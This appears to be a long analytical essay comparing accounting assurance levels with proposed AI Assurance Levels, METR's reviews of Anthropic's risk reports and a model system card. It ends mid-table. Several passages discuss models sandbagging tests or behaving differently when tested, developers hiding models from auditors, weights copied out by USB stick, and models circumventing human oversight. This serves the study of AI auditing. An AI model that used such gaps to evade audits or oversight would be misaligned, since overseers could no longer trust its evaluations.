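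It also can't reveal spillover, which occurs when thorough checking of one figure raises trust in another figure in the same report that the practitioner checked less or not at all. Spillover would be a serious drawback of combined reports, because a company could pay for reasonable assurance on its emissions and gain undeserved trust in its injury rate. Trust in the less-checked figure could also fall, since limited assurance may look worse beside reasonable assurance than it does alone.

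Experiments that compare separate reports can't show whether readers keep track of different levels within one report. Each reader sees only one level, so trust can't spread from a neighbouring figure with a different level, and readers can't match a figure with the wrong level. Bhaskar's students rated a single water disclosure, and the auditor's report they read had one level. Even if readers responded perfectly to the level in such an experiment, they might mix up the levels in a report like BHP's.

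The experiment in which readers reversed the levels offers indirect evidence on whether trust spreads from one part of a report to another. Some participants saw the assurance on sustainability information in a separate report, and others saw it combined with the assurance on the financial statements. Auditors give reasonable assurance on listed companies' financial statements, so a combined report with limited assurance on sustainability contained both levels. If trust spread easily, the financial audit should have made the sustainability information more credible. Participants instead found that information less credible and less reliable in the combined report, which they also found harder to understand. The confusion may have hidden some spread of trust, and trust may spread more easily between two emissions figures than from financial statements to emissions figures.

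Readers may also trust unchecked figures for reasons unrelated to spillover. Sheldon showed 94 people the company's emissions pages without an accountant's report and asked to what extent the figures had been verified. Eighty-two thought someone had verified them at least to some degree. The question may have encouraged this by asking about the extent of verification, but 69 people chose the midpoint of the scale or higher. If many readers assume that a company's published figures have been checked, a label such as "no assurance" may change their opinion more than the choice between limited and reasonable assurance.

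### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would change only the assurance and measure trust in each figure separately. It could use a report from an invented manufacturer that gives its Scope 1 emissions, Scope 2 emissions, water use, injury rate and hours of staff training. All five figures would be close to the industry average, so that good or bad news doesn't dominate the answers. Each participant would receive one of three versions of the report.

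| Version | Two of the first four figures | The other two | Training hours | Labels beside the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All limited | Limited | Limited | None | No |
| Mixed and unmarked | Reasonable | Limited | None | No |
| Mixed and marked | Reasonable | Limited | None | Yes |

In every version, a practitioner's report at the back lists the assurance level for each covered figure, so readers of the unmarked versions have the same information but must look for it. In the mixed versions, half the participants see reasonable assurance on the emissions figures and half see it on the water and injury figures. Without this split, participants might seem to be responding to the level when they only find emissions figures more believable than injury rates.

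Participants rate their confidence in each figure on the 11-point scale that Bhaskar's team used. They are asked which assurance level each figure had only after they finish the ratings, because asking earlier would draw attention to the levels. The researchers should keep people who answer wrongly in the analysis, since they are the readers labels might help. Participants could also choose one figure to have checked again for free. Those who understood that the figures had different levels of assurance should tend to pick one with limited assurance or none.

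The following invented averages show how to read the results for participants who saw the higher level on emissions.

| Version | Scope 1 emissions | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| All limited | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mixed and unmarked | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Mixed and marked | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The injury rate has limited assurance in all three versions, so confidence in it should not change. Here confidence rises by 0.5 in the unmarked version, which is the spillover from the emissions figures, and labels remove this rise. If confidence in the injury rate instead fell to 6.0 in the marked version, the comparison with emissions would make limited assurance look worse than it does alone. The same calculation for training hours would show whether readers also gain trust in a figure that nobody checked.

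A fall to 6.0 would be hard to interpret if participants thought management had chosen the levels, because they might reasonably suspect that the company was hiding something about injuries. Telling half of them that a law set the levels would separate the effect of this suspicion from a contrast effect.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two versions, at the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, the number needed per version is approximately:

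n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings, which was about 1.8 among Bhaskar's students. For a spillover of 0.5 points, *n* is about 200, so the three versions would need about 600 people. Low and Boo's results suggest testing people who know something about assurance separately from people who don't, which would take about 1,200 people. Also splitting the participants by whether a law set the levels would take even more.

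## The proposed AI Assurance Levels

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage announced a new non-profit think tank, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and a paper on auditing AI developers that he wrote with co-authors at dozens of organisations. In the paper, published in January 2026, he and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for outside audits of "frontier" developers, meaning companies whose general-purpose AI systems are no more than a year behind the most capable ones. They borrow the idea of a stated level from accounting and from industries such as aviation, but their scale goes well beyond reasonable assurance. Its top two levels address the possibility that the company is deliberately deceiving the auditor.

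### The four levels

The levels depend heavily on what the auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as a customer can. Gray-box access also shows part of how the model reached an output, such as its written chain of reasoning. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour.

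| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Scope | One system and the decisions about it | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | All the company's activities | The same, with physical checks of hardware and sites |
| Access | Mostly black-box, plus some internal documents | Gray-box, plus safety records and staff interviews | White-box, plus training data and internal messages about safety | The same, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections |
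| Taken on trust | Most of what the company states | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography |
| Confidence | No glaring problems found | Several kinds of error ruled out | Conclusion highly likely to be true | Conclusion holds even if a well-funded company tries to cheat |

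At AAL-1, auditors run their own unpublished tests for dangerous capabilities and do limited red-teaming, which means trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They can also test the model with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. For most other matters, they rely on the company's documents, interviews with key staff and written statements about how the company trained the model. Auditors at this level can detect a model that writes working attack code in a standard test, but not an ability that only a skilled tester could draw out or a safety policy that staff ignore.

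AAL-2 auditors gather most of the evidence themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's tests, read release checklists and incident records, and ask staff in several departments how the company really makes decisions. They look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They also verify most or all of the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They could catch a company that had published only its favourable test results, but they could miss a problem in a system outside their sample.

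At AAL-3, auditors follow major decisions about training and release as the company makes them, and can examine anything they choose. Someone other than the company has to pay them, and an oversight body receives the unredacted report. AAL-4 adds measures from arms control, because the authors think governments may one day need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Several teams work independently, inspectors arrive unannounced, and specialists destroy sample chips to look for tampering.

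A hypothetical case shows what each level adds. A developer claims that none of its models can carry out an advanced cyberattack. This is true of the model it gives the auditor, but the developer has retrained the version it sells and also runs a stronger, undisclosed model internally.

An AAL-1 auditor tests the model provided and finds nothing. An AAL-2 auditor compares that model's statistical "fingerprint" with that of the model on sale and finds that they differ, but has no reason to suspect that the internal model exists. According to the paper, researchers have hardly studied whether a fingerprint would reveal a change to the filters around a model.

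An AAL-3 auditor also checks how the company used its computing power. Suppose the company's chips could have done 100 units of work during the year, its records account for 90, and a major training run takes at least 5. The missing 10 units would be enough for two undisclosed runs, so the auditor keeps investigating. If the records accounted for 97 units, the remaining 3 would be too few for one. This check fails if the company forges its records, so an AAL-4 auditor also collects cryptographically signed evidence from the chips themselves.

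The boundary between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is somewhat unclear. A three-month audit could fit either level. AAL-1 auditors also get access to a model's chain of reasoning, but the proposal's glossary classifies this as gray-box access, which is associated with AAL-2. Two auditors could therefore do similar work and report different levels.

### The recommended starting points

The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general. Auditors can already carry out AAL-1 audits, and the authors count METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first examples. METR is a non-profit evaluator. The authors accept that this amount of work would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other industries, but consider it more informative than a company's self-assessment.

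The authors recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This group could be defined as companies that, in the past year, have produced a system within three months of the state of the art. The general argument is that a higher level is worth paying for when a wrong conclusion would do more harm or the company has a stronger incentive to cut corners. The authors loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

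The authors expected AAL-2 to become practical in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. This would have been a large step, because outside evaluators at the time typically had black-box access for no more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days. The authors leave open which level each developer should eventually need.

The paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. One obstacle is that an auditor at these levels has to know the company has left out nothing important, and an important omission can be as small as a USB stick used to carry a model's weights out of a data centre. Accounting for computing power would limit how large a hidden training run could be, but it wouldn't reveal weights copied this way. The paper also suggests paying rewards to whistleblowers.

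Another obstacle is that the information an auditor most needs is often the company's most sensitive. Software can let an outsider test a model without either side seeing the other's private material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, still take too much computation to be practical at this scale.

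Finally, these levels require continuous monitoring, since a company can switch off a safety feature in moments. The authors point to American bank and nuclear regulators, who place staff inside the companies they oversee. AI developers could accept embedded auditors without waiting for new technology, but the auditors would still need a way to find things nobody showed them. The authors thought that, with significant investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they marked both dates as uncertain.

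### Comparison with limited and reasonable assurance

The proposal calls AAL-1 "limited assurance," and its glossary equates AAL-2 with reasonable assurance. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are higher than any level accountants offer. The name "moderate" for AAL-2 could confuse accountants, who once used that word for the lower of their two levels.

| | Limited and reasonable assurance | AAL-1 to AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|
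| What varies | How much evidence the practitioner gathers, and how deeply | Evidence, access, coverage, duration and the auditor's independence |
| Deception by the company | Scepticism at both levels, but a hidden fraud may escape | Mostly trust at AAL-1, and active attempts to rule out deception at the top |
| Wording | A negative-form conclusion or a positive opinion | No fixed form |
| Later changes | The conclusion concerns a stated period | The conclusion should lapse when the system changes materially |

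#### What the levels vary

An accountant can change the level of assurance and keep everything else the same, as EY did for BHP. At a higher AAL, the auditor also covers more of the company, sees more and has fewer financial ties to it.

The two systems also treat missing evidence differently. A company can't drop from reasonable to limited assurance because records are unavailable. But restricted access is part of the definition of AAL-1, so a developer that didn't want to open its records could choose that level and still receive a clean result. Under the proposal, auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, but this would help only if the company had already agreed to a level at which the auditor could ask for that access.

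An AAL conclusion can also go out of date, because a developer may alter a model's instructions or connect it to new tools the week after an audit. By contrast, BHP's emissions for the year to June 2026 will not change, even if someone later corrects the estimate. Under the proposal, certificates would name the version and settings they cover, and would lose their status when something material changes. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

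#### Deception

The authors say that financial auditors have historically had little success at finding deliberate fraud. They conclude that an audit system must either openly exclude some kinds of deception or pay for unusually deep investigation. The lowest AALs exclude some kinds of deception, while the highest provide for the deeper investigation.

AAL-1 is weaker in one respect than the limited assurance it is named after. A practitioner giving limited assurance still has to question what management says, as in the IAASB's food manufacturer example, but AAL-1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. AAL-2 auditors still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them, whereas a practitioner giving reasonable assurance has to stay alert to that possibility. Equating AAL-2 with reasonable assurance therefore overstates AAL-2 on this point.

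The authors also propose stricter independence at higher levels. They cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting, so an unfavourable opinion could have cost it far more than the audit fee. At AAL-1, the authors ask mainly for standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. An accountant, by contrast, has to be independent at either level of assurance.

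Unlike a fuel meter in an emissions audit, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, so a test result could be misleading even if the company is honest. Auditors begin to check for this behavior at AAL-2, and the authors expect that auditors will eventually need much stronger methods to rule out sophisticated deception by models as well as people.

#### Wording

The proposal includes an example conclusion for each level. At AAL-1, the auditor reports that a three-week evaluation with API access found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This resembles the accountants' negative form, except that the auditor includes the time and access in the same sentence, so a reader who saw only that sentence would know how light the work was.

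At AAL-2, the auditor confirms that it reproduced the company's capability tests and that the company followed its own release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor reports no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. In the AAL-4 example, the auditor confirms that the company obeyed restrictions on retraining models for dangerous purposes, even allowing for attempts to cheat. These are positive statements, as in a reasonable assurance opinion, but the auditor does not say that the information is correct "in all material respects".

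All four examples concern fairly specific facts. Elsewhere, the authors suggest a much broader conclusion, in which the auditor agrees with the company that its models currently pose a low risk. They don't show how confidence in the specific facts would carry over to that judgement. An auditor could be nearly certain that a company reran its tests properly and still be unsure whether the tests measured the right danger.

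The paper's discussion of penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its computer systems, illustrates the gap. If the testers break in, the defences are weak, but if they fail, a government's hackers might still succeed. Similarly, when an auditor can't get a model to assist with an attack, the result depends on both the model and the auditor's skill.

As in accounting, a high assurance level can accompany a bad result. The authors mostly use favourable examples, though, because they expect companies to fix problems before the auditor publishes.

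### Whether a single claim can have its own level

Each AI Assurance Level applies to an audit as a whole and describes the auditor's confidence in conclusions about "a given company's safety and security practices". Audits cover more at higher levels, from one system at AAL-1 to the whole company at AAL-3. In the proposed outline of an audit report, the auditor states the level, the scope, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. Unlike ISSA 5000, the outline does not provide for marking some conclusions with a different level.

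They prefer to assess the whole company because a finding can be correct about one part and misleading about the rest. An auditor might approve a well-behaved public model while a riskier one runs internally. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for example when software lets a model carry out a long series of actions that each look harmless. Strong security on a public product achieves little if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server.

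This is a good argument against treating one well-checked claim as evidence that a company is safe, but a weaker one against grading claims. If a developer reports that a named model scored 40 percent on a named test, an undisclosed second model doesn't make that score wrong, though it could easily falsify a claim that all the company's models pose a low risk. After the same months of work, an auditor might therefore be able to support the first claim with much more confidence than the second.

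Parts of the proposal already point towards separate levels. The authors suggest using higher levels for the risks that concern people most, and an audit may cover only some kinds of risk. They want auditors to check different claims at different intervals, perhaps reviewing a company's management once or twice a year but monitoring the behaviour of its public models continuously. They also discuss European product rules, which let manufacturers declare that their own products meet the requirements but involve an outside body when a product is high-risk.

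A single level would also fit badly when specialists do different parts of the audit. Suppose a biology team spends four months rerunning a developer's tests, while a security team spends three weeks reading documents. Rating the whole audit AAL-2 would exaggerate the security work, but rating it AAL-1 would hide most of what the biology team did. The auditor could explain the difference in the reasoning section, but the authors propose that the public get only a standard summary of the scope, level and conclusions. It would be more accurate for that summary to give a separate level for each team's work.

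AAL-1 and AAL-2 would be the easiest levels to mix. Access is cumulative, so an auditor equipped for AAL-2 can also do AAL-1 work. But some requirements, such as auditor independence, can't vary by claim, so an auditor who doesn't meet the independence rules for AAL-2 can't reach that level on any part of the report. At AAL-3 and above, the auditor needs access to the whole company, so there would be less reason to keep some claims at a lower level.

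### Levels in the 2026 audit laws

Illinois and California passed laws on outside AI audits in 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large AI developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. The law, SB 315, applies to companies with revenue above $500 million, according to *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (MS Law Group, 2026). The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

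The synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. It doesn't mention a level of assurance, though the law itself may set one. If it doesn't, one developer could get a brief review and another a long investigation, and both could call the result their annual audit.

The audit covers compliance, which is narrower than safety. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a developer to publish a framework that covers, among other things, the risk that a model it uses internally will circumvent human oversight. An auditor could confirm that the developer had followed its procedure for assessing that risk without judging whether the risk was low.

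On 9 September, California's governor approved AB 1405 ("Artificial intelligence: auditors: registration"; CalMatters, 2026). The law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (MLex, 2026). Because those standards concern the auditor, a reader could learn from the registry that an auditor was independent, but not how thoroughly it had checked a particular claim.

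The other law, SB 813, sets up a system for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, which does not set a level of assurance for any claim. The audits it defines cover the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. No developer has to have an audit, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

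The missing level could matter in court because SB 813 treats a light audit and a deep one alike. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard would be relevant but not conclusive evidence under the law. The judge would have to examine the auditor's work to decide how much weight the audit deserved.

The detailed rules could still introduce assurance levels. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards where practicable, and those standards include limited and reasonable assurance. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement begins.

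## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Since October 2025, it has published reviews of reports in which Anthropic argues that its Claude models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR states its conclusions in ordinary language, such as "we agree" or "it is plausible", so readers have to work out for themselves how much checking supports each one.

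### What a risk report claims

Anthropic wrote the first report partly as practice for obligations it might later face under its own safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible sabotage risk. This is the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, acts on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

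Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers chemical and biological weapons and automated R&D, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The misalignment part has eight numbered claims. The last column below is an inference about what a reviewer would need besides the report.

| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's wording | Further evidence a reviewer would need |
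|---|---|---|
| 1. Strong hidden capabilities | Unlikely | Raw results of capability tests |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Incident records |
| 3. Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely | Training records and alignment tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low | The range of contexts tested |
| 5. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Tests of the safeguards |
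| 6. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Tests of the safeguards |
| 7. Threat modelling | Sufficient | Expert judgement |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low | Security and access records |

The middle column contains Anthropic's own estimates and does not show how thoroughly anyone has checked them. A reviewer could be very confident that "somewhat likely" is right for claim 6, or have no idea whether "very unlikely" is right for claim 3.

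Claim 3 rests on four more weakly worded claims, two of which support "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion than any one alone. In a hypothetical example, experience with earlier models suggests a 20 percent chance of a hidden problem. The alignment tests would catch three quarters of such problems and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80), or about 6 percent.

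This calculation assumes the tests work equally well on the problems that earlier experience would have missed. If the tests would miss all of those problems, the chance stays at 20 percent. A reviewer could therefore accept all four supporting claims and still reject claim 3, so claim 3 would need its own level of assurance.

### The pilot and the reviews of spring 2026

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material, and METR interviewed staff. This was more access than METR had ever had for an evaluation. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

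In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version and a draft internal review, and METR asked the company roughly two dozen questions. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved the report in places. METR published one review of the February text and another of a revised version from 3 March, and promised a third if the final public text changed in a way that affected METR's opinions. An accountant's conclusion likewise applies to a particular version of a document.

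METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed little risk from automated R&D. Anthropic planned changes in response to the first version of the review. METR (2026) updated the review to account for those changes but still wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

METR criticised Anthropic's use of a survey about how people used the model, citing its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. It also pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Sample size matters because, for example, if 14 percent of the wider group would report a dramatic effect, a sample of 20 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

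METR found that Anthropic's argument did not establish its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. This finding differs from both an adverse conclusion and a disclaimer.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

METR reviewed the misalignment and automated R&D sections of the August report separately. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". METR's latest review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November and drew on a much larger investigation, whose results METR published the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

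| | Misalignment (October) | Automated R&D (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | A private version of the report, extensive internal data and staff interviews |
| Amount of work | "Relatively lightweight" | About 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication and redact anything | To redact any non-public information |
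| Use of those rights | No redactions | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the companion assessment |

According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work. AI companies give it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. Unlike Enron's auditor, METR has no audit fee to lose, but it needs the companies' cooperation to do its work.

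The October terms let Anthropic veto publication, which would concern an accountant because the published reviews may look better than the full set if a company can block unfavourable ones. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions before publication and made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The critical May review is also evidence that unfavourable conclusions can reach the public.

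*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, summarizes the October review as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. METR's reviewers used only Anthropic's own report, so they could judge whether the argument was coherent but couldn't check the evidence behind any of the eight claims. A practitioner giving even limited assurance has to gather some evidence beyond the company's own account.

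### METR's conclusions in November

In the November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was low for the models of 15 July. But it also thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger becomes serious. A summary that said only that METR agreed the risk was low would omit the more worrying conclusion.

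The table below adds the companion assessment's main conclusions, as KSL and thezvi report them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

| Question | METR's conclusion | Relation to Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Was catastrophic risk from the July models low? | "We agree" | Agreement |
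| Had those models crossed the early-warning threshold? | Plausible | Reservation |
| Did the public report describe the acceleration fairly? | It "overall understates" the acceleration | Disagreement |
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving? | About twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times | METR's own estimate |
| Is AI the main cause? | Probably responsible for more than half of the acceleration | METR's own estimate |
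| Will something stop further acceleration? | METR observed no bottleneck that would | METR's own finding |

These conclusions differ in strength. "We agree" is a positive statement, like a reasonable assurance opinion. "Plausible" could mean a 20 percent or a 60 percent chance. The conclusion about bottlenecks is worded negatively, as accountants word limited assurance conclusions, and its value depends on how hard METR looked. Thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers lack the information that ISSA 5000 requires with every limited assurance conclusion.

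METR also disclosed some internal disagreement. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. This wording is less tidy but arguably more informative than an assurance practitioner's report, which normally gives one conclusion on behalf of the firm and doesn't show whether anyone on the team had doubts.

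Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, went further than the organisation did. Thezvi quotes her as writing, after she read her colleagues' assessment, that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Her statement doesn't conflict with METR's, because she was writing in November and METR used the word "plausible" about the models of mid-July. But a reader who combined the two statements would attribute to METR a firmer conclusion than it published.

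### The dispute over a factor of two

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

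1.97 is 1.5 percent below 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, but it gave readers a firm upper limit that its writers doubted in private. Under ISSA 5000, even a misleading tone can be a material misstatement, so a practitioner who had access to both versions would have had grounds to ask for different wording.

However, METR's headline estimate does not prove that Anthropic's sentence was false. If the rate of improvement rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 60 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.6, and "not yet by a factor of 2" would be correct. The rest might come from more staff or computing power. Improvement in models is also a different quantity from the speed of research. The contrast between Anthropic's public and private wording is better evidence for METR's criticism.

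METR found this disagreement only because it could read the private version. A reviewer who saw only the public report could have confirmed that it was clear and internally consistent without learning that Anthropic had expressed more doubt elsewhere.

### Redactions and outside criticism

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk in the companion assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

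METR says that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, and concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal for such important questions. Brinsa complains that the public "got the verdict without the evidence".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what drove the acceleration would be commercially harmful and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his.

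Redacting evidence from a published review weakens its conclusions less than withholding the evidence from the reviewer. METR saw the November evidence and could form a view on it, but in October it never saw the evidence behind Anthropic's report. Accountants also keep most of their evidence private. For example, EY published no list of the work behind its opinion on BHP's emissions. But EY's readers can look up the standard the opinion had to meet, whereas METR's readers depend much more on METR's reputation.

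Anthropic has since given METR broader rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, as of 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Neither review of the August report took place under these terms. If the terms had applied in November, Anthropic might have had to leave more of the evidence in.

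Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs criticized the new arrangement, telling Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents, and calls conclusions about the documents it doesn't read "sampling error dressed up as assurance". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard.

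Krell's objection is partly about scale, since accountants also examine samples. An accountant can choose invoices at random from a known total and estimate how many errors remain. METR's team has no such list of everything that might matter at Anthropic. METR could partly answer Krell by publishing which areas its team examined and which it did not.

METR has been similarly cautious about its own work. In a pilot earlier in 2026, several companies let METR assess the risks from their internal use of AI and gave up the right to approve the resulting publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements but warns that METR did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

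### What changed after the pilot

The reviews became more specific about dates. In the pilot, Anthropic extended its conclusion to future models within a stated scope, so readers had to decide whether a new model fell inside it. In November, METR tied its conclusion to the models of 15 July, much as an accountant's conclusion specifies a reporting period. The date also makes the delay obvious, because the review appeared 16 weeks later. METR believed Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before.

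The October reviewers saw less than the pilot's reviewers had a year earlier, because they worked only from the internal report. A reader who assumes that later reviews are deeper would overrate the October one. METR reduces this risk by stating the scope and redaction terms before its findings.

### Whether readers could assign a level to each claim

Assurance requires criteria, and METR had them for only some of its conclusions. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for automated R&D, which METR could compare with the evidence. Anthropic wrote that threshold and updated it after the previous risk report, but company-made criteria are not unusual, and BHP's safety figures also rely partly on BHP's own criteria. "Low" catastrophic risk is harder to check because two careful reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the risk is low. In its spring reviews, METR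 organised its comments under headings such as "adequacy of information" and "analytical rigor", which describe qualities of an argument but don't set a minimum standard.

The table below applies the accountants' assurance levels to METR's conclusions. METR did not assign these levels, and they are only inferences from the access METR had and the wording it used.

| Conclusion | Criteria | Work behind it | Closest level |
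|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk is low (October) | A judgement about "low" | Reading Anthropic's internal report | Below limited |
| Automated R&D risk is low (November) | A judgement about "low" | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Perhaps limited |
| The July models may have crossed the threshold | Anthropic's threshold | The same | None, since it expresses doubt |
| The public report understates the acceleration | Consistency with the private evidence | Comparing both versions and other internal data | Perhaps reasonable, with an unfavourable conclusion |
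| No bottleneck will stop further acceleration | None stated | Redacted | Impossible to tell |

A reader can judge the level of assurance behind the October conclusion with some confidence because METR disclosed that it used a single document. The level behind the November conclusion on overall risk is harder to judge. METR had eleven weeks with internal data, but an outsider would also need to know how much it tested that data. For reasonable assurance, a practitioner would have to test whether the data were accurate and complete, for instance by tracing a sample of benchmark scores back to the original test runs.

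The conclusion that the public report understates the acceleration may deserve the highest assurance level in the table, even though it is unfavourable, because METR had both documents and could compare their wording directly. The conclusion that overall risk was low, however, depends on forecasts of what a model will do and on judgements about evidence that METR found ambiguous.

Assurance applies to information that someone other than the reviewer has reported, so METR's own estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled doesn't belong in the table. Another reviewer would have to check METR's calculation before the estimate could have a level of assurance, and Anthropic has mostly redacted the data needed for that check.

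## One AI system card, claim by claim

Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model, covering the model's capabilities, safety tests and risk conclusions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, draws on the August risk report that METR reviewed. It also includes test results and judgements about weapons, so one document contains very different kinds of claims.

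The table below lists four claims that Anthropic published with the model. The author, not an assurer, assigned the grades in the last column, assuming an independent practitioner with full access to Anthropic's records.

| Claim | Criteria | Evidence | Outside checking reported | Level an assurer could now support (author's grade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored 66.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The benchmark's tasks and scoring rules | Records of the test runs | Outside evaluators ran their own capability tests | Reasonable |
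| It reaches the CB-1 weapons threshold but not CB-2 | Anthropic's own thresholds | Biological and chemical tests, and comparison with an earlier model | None cited beside the claim in the executive summary | Reasonable for the decision to treat it as CB-1; limited for "not CB-2" |
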